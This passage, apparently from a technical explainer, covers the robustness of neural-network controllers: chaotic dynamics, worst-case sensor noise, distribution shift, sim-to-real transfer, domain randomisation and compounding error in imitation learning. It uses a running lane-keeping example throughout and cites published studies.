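For the car, λ = ln 0.9, or about −0.105. When λ is positive, small gaps grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is 1/λ. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this time as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated these exponents for controllers trained with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. With no controller acting, the exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents in the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. All three algorithms gave positive exponents in the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah". The simulations were deterministic, so the controller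 and the body together produced the growth without further noise.

In one example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps and a large difference in total reward. Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.16 on the same walking task. At that rate, a small gap grows about 3,000-fold in 50 steps.

Such growth does not by itself make a controller unsafe. Young and Pugeault found chaos, in which nearby trajectories separate but stay within a limited region. Two walkers may fall out of step while both keep walking. Similarly, Dreamer V3 kept the pole near upright even though the pole's exact motion was unpredictable. But chaos makes one test run a poor guide to the next, and good average performance can hide some very poor runs.

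Young and Pugeault also added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. Its internal model predicts three futures from the same state, and the penalty grows with the spread between them. For a walker that only has to stand, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 and the reward from 973 to 962. For the cheetah, the exponent fell only from 0.034 to 0.028, while the reward dropped by 8%. On the pole swing-up task, the exponent rose, but so did the reward. When they added Gaussian noise to the readings, the penalty improved performance on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two.

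### The least noise that causes a failure

An earlier study approached the problem from the worst case. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, searched for the least sensor noise that can drive a controller from a safe state into an unsafe one. Their method covers networks that choose from a fixed list of actions:

1. In the current state, find the smallest reading error that would make the network choose each possible action. The network's normal action requires no error.
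2. Simulate the state that follows each action. Repeating this builds a tree of possible futures.
3. Label each future with the largest error it has required so far.
4. Always extend the future with the smallest label, and stop at the first unsafe state.

By then the search has checked every route that requires less noise, so smaller errors cannot cause a failure for the given starting state and number of steps.

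In tests of a network version of ACAS Xu, which steers uncrewed aircraft away from collisions, errors of 0.63% of the sensor range were enough to cause a collision. For a network that flies one aircraft in formation with another, the smallest sufficient error was 7.1%, or just under 100 feet in position.

These figures describe the worst possible sequence of errors, not a typical one. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the minimum was 1.6% of the range, but two published methods of deliberate attack failed below 13%, and random noise, unlike those attacks, is not directed at causing failure. None of the failures in the study came from an error at a single step, and in both aircraft tasks most of the sequences contained errors at more than three-quarters of the steps.

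The two measures can differ widely, as the lane-keeping example shows. A car that starts in the lane never leaves it if no error exceeds 0.6 m, but a constant error slightly above 0.6 m eventually pushes it out, so the minimum noise is 0.6 m. Ordinary errors exceed this at 23% of steps, yet the car is outside the lane at fewer than one step in five million, because the errors are rarely in the same direction for long enough.

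The method becomes slow when the tree has many branches, and it does not directly handle continuous actions. When Krish and colleagues replayed their noise sequences on a version of the formation controller with continuous actions, the aircraft came close but none collided.

Later work addresses controllers that rely on cameras. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. It models uncertainty as geometric changes to the image, which are more realistic than independent errors in each pixel. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model that turns a state and a random input into an observation, so methods designed for controllers that read the state directly can also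 handle camera-based ones. The paper's safety criterion again covers every possible trajectory, so it does not measure how probable a failure is.

### Bad trajectories that persist

The lane-keeping car has only one resting point, the lane centre, and returns towards it from anywhere. Other controllers can have additional resting points, or cycles. Noise may push the system into one of these, and the controller then no longer brings it back.

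Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such behaviour in two simulated tasks, holding a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a cart. They trained deep networks, then fitted small networks and short formulas to imitate them. They used an evolutionary search to look for starting states that led to the worst scores. They then used interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error, to prove that the bad behaviour in the trajectories they found was not a numerical artefact.

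One formula for the pendulum averaged a return of about −200 or better in ordinary tests, where 0 is perfect. The search found a starting state from which the formula scored −9,870 over 1,000 steps, the same score as a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout. Such trajectories were stable, so a slight disturbance would not end them.

Most of the proofs concern the formulas and small networks. The deep networks were more robust, although they too had persistent trajectories. For the deep network on the cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved that the system can repeat a cycle forever, but the cycle was a small oscillation near the target. The search also found a disastrous run for the same network when the simulation used half the original time step, but the proof method could not confirm its score. The study therefore supports the limited conclusion that a high average return does not rule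 out persistent failure from particular states, even without noise.

### Training with noise

Engineers can add random errors to the readings during training so that the network learns actions that work despite them. The lane-keeping car shows the benefit and the drawback of this method. Suppose gusts also push the car sideways at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and training minimises the average squared offset.

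With exact readings, the best gain is 1. It cancels the whole offset at once, leaving only the latest gust, so the standard deviation of the offset is 5 cm. If the readings become noisy, the standard deviation with this gain rises to 50 cm. Training with the noise present gives a best gain of 0.095 and reduces the standard deviation to 16 cm. With exact readings, however, this lower gain gives a standard deviation of 12 cm, more than twice the 5 cm achieved with a gain of 1. The right amount of training noise therefore depends on the noise in service, and too much makes the controller respond too slowly.

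### Jitter and smoothing

Noise also makes actions jittery. In the lane-keeping example, the reading error is much larger than the typical offset, so each movement is in an almost random direction and the car reverses direction about five times a second. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace such jitter to noisy observations and to a policy whose output changes sharply with its input, and warn that it wears out motors and creates safety risks. Their network has a separate layer for each cause. The first splits recent observations into frequencies and learns which to suppress. The second keeps the Lipschitz constant low by penalising a large Jacobian during training. They tested the design in simulation and on a real miniature vehicle.

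Smoothing a controller's actions does not always make its trajectory safer. Suppose the lane-keeping controller acts on a running average that gives the newest reading a weight of 20% and the previous average 80%. The standard deviation of its movements falls from 5.1 to 1.7 cm, but the standard deviation of the offset falls only from 11.5 to 11.2 cm. The loop was already averaging the errors over many steps, so the filter mainly makes the steering smoother and the ride more comfortable.

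Another approach trains the network to give similar actions in similar states. CAPS adds Gaussian noise to each state and penalises the difference between the actions for the original and noisy states. It also penalises abrupt changes in action from one step to the next. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) proposes ASAP, which compares each action with the one predicted from the previous state, so it uses only states that actually occurred. The paper's jitter score gives more weight to faster oscillations. The results below are for simulated one-legged and two-legged robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

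| Training | One-legged: jitter | One-legged: return | Two-legged: jitter | Two-legged: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.709 | 2,902 | 1.764 | 2,654 |
| PPO with CAPS | 0.281 | 2,362 | 0.565 | 2,179 |
| PPO with ASAP | 0.179 | 2,691 | 0.345 | 3,128 |

CAPS reduced the return by nearly a fifth on both robots, while ASAP reduced it by 7% on one and increased it on the other. The standard deviations of the returns are around 1,000, so these differences are much less certain than the drop in jitter. Over six tasks, ASAP reduced jitter by an average of 43%. On a simulated robot arm, it also reduced the average distance from the target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. Kwak and Hwang suggest that too much smoothing harms performance on tasks that require rapid changes of action, which would explain the lower return on the one-legged robot.

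### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random errors with the most harmful ones within a set limit. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured the resulting loss of performance on a real wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised the person's start and stop gestures from camera images, and another turned laser distance readings into one of seven movements.

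The gesture network's accuracy on clean images was 98.4% with ordinary training, 92.8% with adversarial training against changes of up to 1 brightness level per pixel (out of 256), and 71.9% with adversarial training against changes of up to 2 levels. In seven test scenarios, the robot misread two gestures with ordinary training, two with the weaker adversarial training and 18 with the stronger.

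For the movement network, a related method guaranteed that the robot would not drive forward when the laser detected something within 20 cm. Three versions of this rule covered increasingly wide ranges of readings. The network with ordinary training completed all seven scenarios, while those with the guarantee completed five, four and none as the rule became stricter. However, a crafted laser reading could make the ordinary network drive the robot forward with a large object 10 cm ahead.

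The two intermediate networks failed only while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations the rule covered. They had become too conservative about advancing, even where it was safe. Lechner and colleagues had only 1,825 training images and 2,705 laser scans, so a larger data set might have reduced the loss. Their results still show why a network with a safety guarantee for one kind of input also needs to be tested on the whole task.

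## How new operating conditions change a controller's behaviour

Random reading errors change from step to step, so the lane-keeping car partly averages them out, but a new operating condition usually lasts for the whole drive. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) model this difference in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, noise takes a new value at every step, while the properties of the sensors, motors and body stay fixed during a run but may differ between training and use. They found that choosing an algorithm by its training performance led to the wrong choice when conditions changed.

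### Inputs that training did not cover

When the input distribution shifts, the network receives readings that were rare or absent in training, so its output distribution changes even though the network itself does not. Accuracy on the training data constrains the network's outputs only at the training readings and, if the network is smooth, close to them.

Suppose the lane-keeping network has a third neuron that adds 0.3·max(0, o − 2) to the action. This neuron returns zero for every reading below 2 m. If all the training readings are below 2 m, the neuron doesn't affect the training error, so training leaves its weights at their random starting values. The network still fits its training data perfectly.

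Now suppose the car starts 3.5 m to the right of the lane centre, in the neighbouring lane. The correct action is still a movement to the left. The first two neurons contribute −0.35 and the third contributes 0.45, so the car moves 10 cm further right. Without noise, its distance beyond the 3 m mark grows by 20% per step, and after one second it is about 6 m from the lane centre. (A controller's own errors can also take it into unfamiliar states without any outside change.)

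### The same state through changed sensors

A sensor shift changes the function h, so the same state produces a different reading. In some cases, such as long evening shadows in TaxiNet's images, the right action for each reading stays the same.

In other cases, the correct action changes too. Suppose a garage refits the car's camera off-centre, so that every reading is 20 cm too far to the right. A reading of 20 cm to the right now means the car is centred, but the network still moves it left. The car settles around a point 20 cm left of the centre, and its chance of being outside the lane rises to about 0.024%, roughly 1,400 times the nominal figure. The added error is less than half the standard deviation of the ordinary noise, but unlike the noise, it doesn't average out over successive readings.

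Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied TaxiNet in a flight simulator in the morning, evening and night, under both clear and overcast skies. They sampled the controller's steering commands at about a million points and used these samples to train a second network to predict the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds.

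Cloud made little difference, probably because TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before it processes an image. The aircraft's own evening shadow also had little effect. Night removed some failures and added others. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network confused a painted side marking with the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely. From another state, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because darkness hid the centreline itself. An average score for each time of day could hide both changes.

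The size of the network's estimation error poorly predicted these failures. The aircraft later recovered from some large errors, but some small ones led it off the runway. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the network on images from failures, the set of unsafe starting states shrank by 20%. At an airport not included in the added training data, average estimation error fell by 10%, but the retrained controller performed worse than the original from some starting states.

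A failure detector built from morning and night images at three airports had a threshold meant to catch 99.5% of images that lead to failure. On clear evenings at a fourth airport, it caught 98.1%, so its miss rate was almost four times the target. The 99.5% guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold. A shift in sensor inputs can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as the controller.

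### A different response to the same action

Suppose a dynamics shift makes the lane-keeping car answer steering twice as strongly, so that a command to move 5 cm moves it 10 cm, while the network and the sensor stay the same. The rule for the next state becomes

y′ = y + 2u = 0.8y − 0.2ε.

The car now behaves as it would with a gain of 0.2, so the standard deviation of its offset settles at 0.167 m. The lane limit is 3.6 standard deviations from the centre instead of 5.23. The chance that the car is outside the lane rises to about 3 in 10,000, about 1,900 times the nominal value. On average, the car is outside the lane for one step every five minutes instead of one step every week.

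Without noise, the stronger steering would only correct the car's offset faster. The added risk comes from its combination with noisy readings.

| Reading noise (standard deviation) | Ordinary steering | Doubled steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.115 m; outside 0.000017% of the time | 0.167 m; outside 0.03% of the time |
| 1 m | 0.229 m; outside 0.9% of the time | 0.333 m; outside 7.2% of the time |

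Doubling the steering response multiplies the standard deviation by 1.45, and doubling the noise multiplies it by 2. These effects multiply together, so doubling both increases the standard deviation by a factor of 2.9. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) make the general point in *L1-DRAC* that random disturbances can worsen the effects of an incorrect model of the dynamics.

The standard deviation of the network's commands rises only from 5.1 to 5.3 cm, so a monitor that checks only the commands could easily miss the change. Measuring accuracy on the training data would not reveal it either, because the network still gives exactly the actions it learned. Those actions are now twice as strong as they should be, but the data from the old car do not include the new response.

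Control theory uses the gap metric to judge how far a system may change. The metric measures the distance between two linear systems, from 0 to 1, by comparing the input-output pairs each can produce. A controller has a stability margin on the same scale, and the controller stabilizes any system whose distance from the original is less than that margin.

Stability is a much weaker requirement than staying in the lane. The lane-keeping loop remains stable until the steering is 20 times as strong, but doubling the steering strength raises the risk of leaving the lane 1,900-fold. The stability limit also depends on the rest of the loop, and it falls to about 2.8 times if readings arrive half a second late. Most neural-network controllers are nonlinear, so the standard theory applies to them only approximately, near a chosen operating point.

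### From simulation to real race cars

In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues tested both input and dynamics shifts on one-tenth-scale cars. Their four networks turned nine laser distance readings into a steering angle. Two learned by imitating a conventional path-following program, one with data from one track and the other with data from three. The other two learned on a single track using the reinforcement-learning algorithms DDPG and SAC. All trained in simulation at a constant 1 metre per second.

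The table gives the share of runs without a collision, from 30 runs per simulated condition and 10 on the real track.

| Condition | Imitation, one track | Imitation, three tracks | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training track | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same track at 1.5 m/s | 93% | 97% | 0% | 80% |
| Same track with traffic cones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Track with a junction | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
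| Track with sharp turns | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Real car and track | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100%, with bumps |

All four networks were perfect on the main training track, so their results there could not be used to predict which would fail elsewhere. The increase in speed was a dynamics shift, because the same steering angle now took the car further before the next correction. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the reinforcement-learning networks' greater losses at this speed to cutting corners close to the walls. The path-following program kept to the middle of the track, so the networks trained to imitate it had more room for error.

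The network trained on three tracks had the best record across the simulated tracks, two of which the other networks had never encountered. But when it controlled the real car, the car hit the side of the track before completing the first turn in every run. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the extra simulated data had fitted the network too closely to the simulator, but they did not test this.

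SAC went furthest on the real track, averaging 62 m in a minute compared with 54 m for the imitation network trained on one track, but it bumped the side an average of 4.7 times per run. The simulated tests counted a bump as a collision, so SAC would have failed by that standard.

Some imitation networks with very low errors on held-out data could not complete a lap. Each column in the table describes one trained network, chosen as the best of at least three, so the results are only weak evidence of which training method is safer in general. They are stronger evidence that success under one change does not predict success under another.

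### Bounds on the loss of performance

Theory can limit how much average performance falls. For an input shift, let ℓ(o) be the loss at input o, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the distribution of inputs in training and q the distribution in use. Then

|E_q[ℓ(o)] − E_p[ℓ(o)]| ≤ ½·Σ|q(o) − p(o)|.

E_p and E_q are averages under the two distributions, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions.

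The bound follows from an identity in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). The probability mass that two distributions share equals one minus their total variation distance. This shared mass contributes equally to both average losses, so they can differ only because of the remaining mass, where the loss can change by at most 1.

Suppose the loss is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise, and new conditions change 1% of the inputs. Under the bound, the probability of an unsafe action rises by at most 0.01. If this probability was 1 in 10 million before, it could become 100,000 times as high without exceeding the bound.

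For a dynamics shift, the standard result is the simulation lemma. It compares the same policy in two systems:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

- V and V̂ are the expected total rewards in the two systems from the same starting state, with each step's reward between 0 and 1.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.
- ε_T is the largest difference between the systems' next-state probabilities from any one state, with the absolute differences summed over all next states.
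- ε_R is the largest difference between the expected rewards they give in any one state.

Lobel and Parr show why this bound is often too large. It adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, and the total can soon exceed all the probability there is. They instead calculate how much probability the two systems' state distributions must still share. After t steps, this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. The result is the tighter bound

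|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also constructed a pair of systems that reaches this bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that uses more information, averaging the transition error over the states the policy visits in the model. A large error in a state the policy never reaches therefore does not loosen the bound.

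The lane-keeping car shows how loose even the tight bound can be. Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 for each step inside the lane and γ is 0.99, so the greatest possible total is 100. With doubled steering, the difference in next-state probabilities at the lane centre is about 0.65. Even if the difference were no greater anywhere else, the original bound would allow a loss of about 3,200, which is 32 times the greatest possible total. The tight bound would allow a loss of 97, while the actual loss is about 0.03.

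A small average loss does not guarantee safety either. A car that is outside its lane 0.03% of the time could briefly touch the line every five minutes, or leave the lane for 11 seconds once every ten hours. Both can reduce the average reward by the same amount, but the second is far more likely to end in a crash. These bounds do not show which unsafe states the car enters or how long it stays in them.

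In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) train a second network to translate each of the controller's actions for the new system. They give conditions under which the outputs of the old and new systems stay within a chosen distance of each other at every step. For example, if that distance is 10 cm and the old system is a car that always stays at least 10 cm inside the lane limit, the new car cannot cross the limit. The method needs simulations of both systems and bounds on how steeply their responses can change. It models the systems without random noise, and the guarantee covers only the controller with the added translation network.

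### Domain randomisation

Engineers commonly use domain randomisation to prepare a network for changed conditions. They train it in many variations of a simulation, where each run may have a different mass, friction, motor strength, delay or camera position. The network has to learn actions that work across the range.

How well a controller transfers depends on what is varied in training. In *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains* (2004), Gomez and Miikkulainen tested an early relative of this method on balancing two poles on a cart. They trained controllers in an approximate simulator and then moved them to a more exact one, which stood in for reality. Without noise in training, every controller failed within 50 steps, or one second. Adding sensor noise hardly helped, because it did not prepare the controllers for errors in the dynamics. Adding noise to the simulated motion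 let up to 91% of controllers balance the poles for the full 100,000 steps.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five kinds of variation for vision-language-action models on robot arms. Changes in camera position and table height helped most, both in simulation and on real robots. Changes in background or lighting gave modest gains on their own and helped further when combined with the spatial changes.

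#### The cost of a wider range

The lane-keeping car shows the trade-off. If gusts again push it sideways by a random 5 cm per step, and training uses ordinary or doubled steering with equal probability, the best gain falls from 0.095 to 0.067. The standard deviation of the offset then falls from 18.3 to 16.7 cm on the car with doubled steering, but rises from 16.2 to 16.7 cm on the ordinary car.

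In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on racing drones. They estimated the physical parameters of two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, and trained networks with these parameters either fixed or each varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained another network on a range of parameters that covered both drones. The results below are from three real 12-second flights per network on the 3-inch drone, and from simulated flights with the same starting conditions.

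| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in flight | Mean speed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5–6.6 m/s |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5–6.6 m/s |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.3–6.4 m/s |
| Range covering both drones | 42 | 31 | 6.3–6.4 m/s |

The network without randomisation had the highest reward in simulation and by far the worst result in flight. A variation of 10% fixed most of the problem, and more variation made the drone slower. Three short flights per network are too few to estimate crash rates.

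Randomisation also helped little with systems outside its range. The 5-inch drone has about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of the other drone and responds more than twice as strongly in pitch. In simulation, networks trained for one size crashed in 99.8% to 100% of runs on the other, even with 30% variation. The network trained for both sizes crashed in 5.4% of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2% on the larger.

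A controller can perform poorly on a system even when its training range included that system. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained controllers to swing up a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were hidden from training. Scores closer to zero are better. A controller trained on an incorrect guess scored −771, and one trained across a wide range that included the true values scored −749, a difference within the uncertainty. Ten short measurement runs on the target pendulum raised the score to −344, and fifty raised it to −337.

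Once measurements were available, adding randomisation around the estimate lowered the score. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy trained for the whole range was mediocre on any one pendulum, though the widest ranges may also have needed longer training. They limit their conclusion to systems that the simulator can represent. Their pendulum had only two unknown parameters. A real robot may have friction, delays or loose joints that the simulator omits, and a wider range may be more useful there.

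*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly advises measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising what remains uncertain. It warns that too much variation can make a policy overcautious even on the nominal robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a way to combine the two steps by fitting the range of variation to recorded data from the real system before training.

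#### Limits met in simulation but not in reality

Domain randomisation usually optimises an average over the simulated variations. If a controller shows no unsafe behaviour in half of them and twice the permitted amount in the other half, the average just meets the limit. The controller will exceed that limit on a real system that resembles the second half.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports such violations on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within their safety limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines. The paper's method adds a penalty in states where the randomised simulators predict different next states. With this penalty, both machines stayed within their limits, in tests of five trials on the car and ten on the robot. The car also performed its task better, because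 the more cautious policy no longer overshot the target.

This method guarantees that the expected cost on the real system stays within its limit, provided the penalty is large enough to cover the simulator's error. Nobody can confirm that condition from simulated data alone, since several simulators can make the same wrong prediction. Like the simulation lemma, the guarantee is about an average, so it does not rule out a rare but severe failure.

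The theory is less complete for ordinary domain randomisation. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, all existing bounds on the resulting gap between simulation and reality assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions. Steering angles and motor commands, however, usually vary continuously.

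## How a controller's own errors take it away from its training data

A controller can leave its training conditions even if the road, the sensors and the car stay the same. Many controllers learn by behaviour cloning, which fits a network to recordings of an expert's actions. A good expert rarely strays far from the intended path, so the recordings contain few recoveries. A small error then takes the car into a state the expert never visited, where the network's next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this build-up of errors compounding error.

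In an extreme case, the expert starts the lane-keeping car at the lane centre with exact readings. The car stays there, so every recording pairs a reading of zero with a movement of zero. The networks u = −0.1·o and u = +0.1·o both fit this data perfectly. With the second network, an initial offset of 1 mm grows by 10% per step and takes the car out of its lane in under seven seconds.

### Quadratic growth with discrete actions

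Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the classical bound, which applies most naturally to controllers that choose from a list of actions. Let ε be the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let the cost of each step be between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

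One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner could make its first mistake. Until then, it is in states the expert would also have reached, so the probability that it ever makes a mistake is at most Tε. The other factor comes from the cost after the first mistake, which can be as high as T because the learner may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run.

For example, if a car chooses wrongly at 1 step in 100,000 in familiar states, the bound for a one-minute drive of 600 steps is 3.6. Without compounding it would be 0.006. Nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it errs 0.1% of the time when given the correct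 previous item, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps when it uses its own predictions.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects expert advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a network on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the network control the system, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it and repeat from step 2.

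With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the centre in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly finds that querying the expert cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. DAgger also requires letting a poor controller drive, although the expert can take some of the actions in early rounds.

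Quadratic growth can be avoided when actions are discrete. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with a suitable training loss, imitation in some settings gets no worse as the task gets longer.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These results depend on the learner often choosing exactly the expert's action. A network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches it exactly, however close it comes, so ε is effectively 1 and the bound is useless. Rounding angles to a list of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also compound.

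Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the difficulty is real, even for systems that damp disturbances. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic and unknown to the learner, which receives n expert demonstrations of H steps each and cannot experiment further.
- The expert is deterministic and uses only the current state. Both the expert and the dynamics have limited Lipschitz constants and are smooth, meaning that their curvature is limited too, and the demonstrations stay within a bounded region.
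- The system is exponentially stable, both on its own and under the expert's control.
- The learner's policy also uses only the current state. Its average action has slope at most L and curvature at most M, and any randomness around that average is the same in every state.

Exponential stability means that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

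where the sum runs over steps 1 to t, C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effect of any one difference therefore dies away exponentially. (Under the expert's control, u stands for an input added to the expert's action.)

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of such problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as a constant times εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for every learning method that returns a policy of the permitted kind, some problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

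min{1.05ᴴ·εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning.

### Two systems the demonstrations cannot tell apart

The proof centres on two systems, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the action has two parts, u and v. The numbers below are for one choice of the construction's parameter.

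| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Each expert brings p to zero in one step and shrinks q to a fifth of its value. If the demonstrations start with p = 0, p stays at zero and both experts choose u = −0.6q and v = 0. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical and contain no example of the right response to a non-zero p.

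A learner that copies this behaviour smoothly will act roughly as u = ap − 0.6q near the origin, for some number a. Each step multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. So p shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, and no value satisfies both. Expert 1's value, −1.4, reduces p to zero in one step in system 1 but multiplies it by −2.3 per step in system 2. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes p grow by 15% per step in both, so an error of 1 mm exceeds 1 m after 50 steps.

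A controller that does nothing is stable in both systems. In system 1, a positive p lowers q, which then pulls p back. The expert's −0.6q term cancels this restraint, so a learner that copies it must control p itself, without having seen how. Doing nothing avoids this problem but does not imitate the experts. From p = 0 and q = 1, it lets p jump to 0.6, while either expert would keep p at zero.

A learner could copy these linear experts exactly, so the full construction needs something to cause the first small error. Half of the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The approximation error becomes a small non-zero p at the next step, and the feedback loop amplifies it.

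The exponential growth in error depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, it could consider only policies that stabilise the system. For systems that may be unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues proved exponential growth for every method that learns only from expert demonstrations, even if its policy has memory. Their proof requires the number of state coordinates to grow slowly with the horizon.

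In simulations of the stable construction, training by ordinary behaviour cloning reduced the error on held-out expert data while the error in actual runs rose. Random actions and no action both eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system damped their effects. A validation score on expert data can therefore improve while the controller becomes more dangerous.

### More varied demonstrations

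The most direct remedy is to include the missing states in the data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the two-system example, a single demonstration with a non-zero p would be enough to identify which expert was acting.

Good experts rarely make errors that need correcting, so engineers can disturb them to collect recordings of corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, added random noise to the expert's actions during execution but recorded the actions the expert intended. For the lane-keeping car, random sideways pushes would produce recordings of offsets and corrections, from which a network could learn the gain of 0.1. They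 proved that an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs prevents exponential growth of the error in smooth systems, even those that are unstable without the expert. The undisturbed runs matter because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system.

On a simulated running "cheetah", this method performed about as well as DAgger but needed no expert advice after the initial recordings. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels.

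### Action chunking and diffusion policies

Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them all out before taking another. During a chunk, the learner cannot amplify its own errors by reacting to them, so a stable system has time to damp them. Zhang and colleagues proved that for stable systems, sufficiently long chunks keep the total squared error in a run within a constant factor of the error on expert data, however long the run. The proof assumes that the learned policy is stable under some imagined version of the dynamics, which need not match the real dynamics. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four and eight actions avoided the exponential growth in error.

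Chunking depends on the system being stable on its own. Many robot arms are stable because a fast low-level controller holds them at the commanded position. The simulated cheetah is not, and chunking ruined its performance. The lane-keeping car keeps its offset if nobody steers, so chunking would only delay its corrections.

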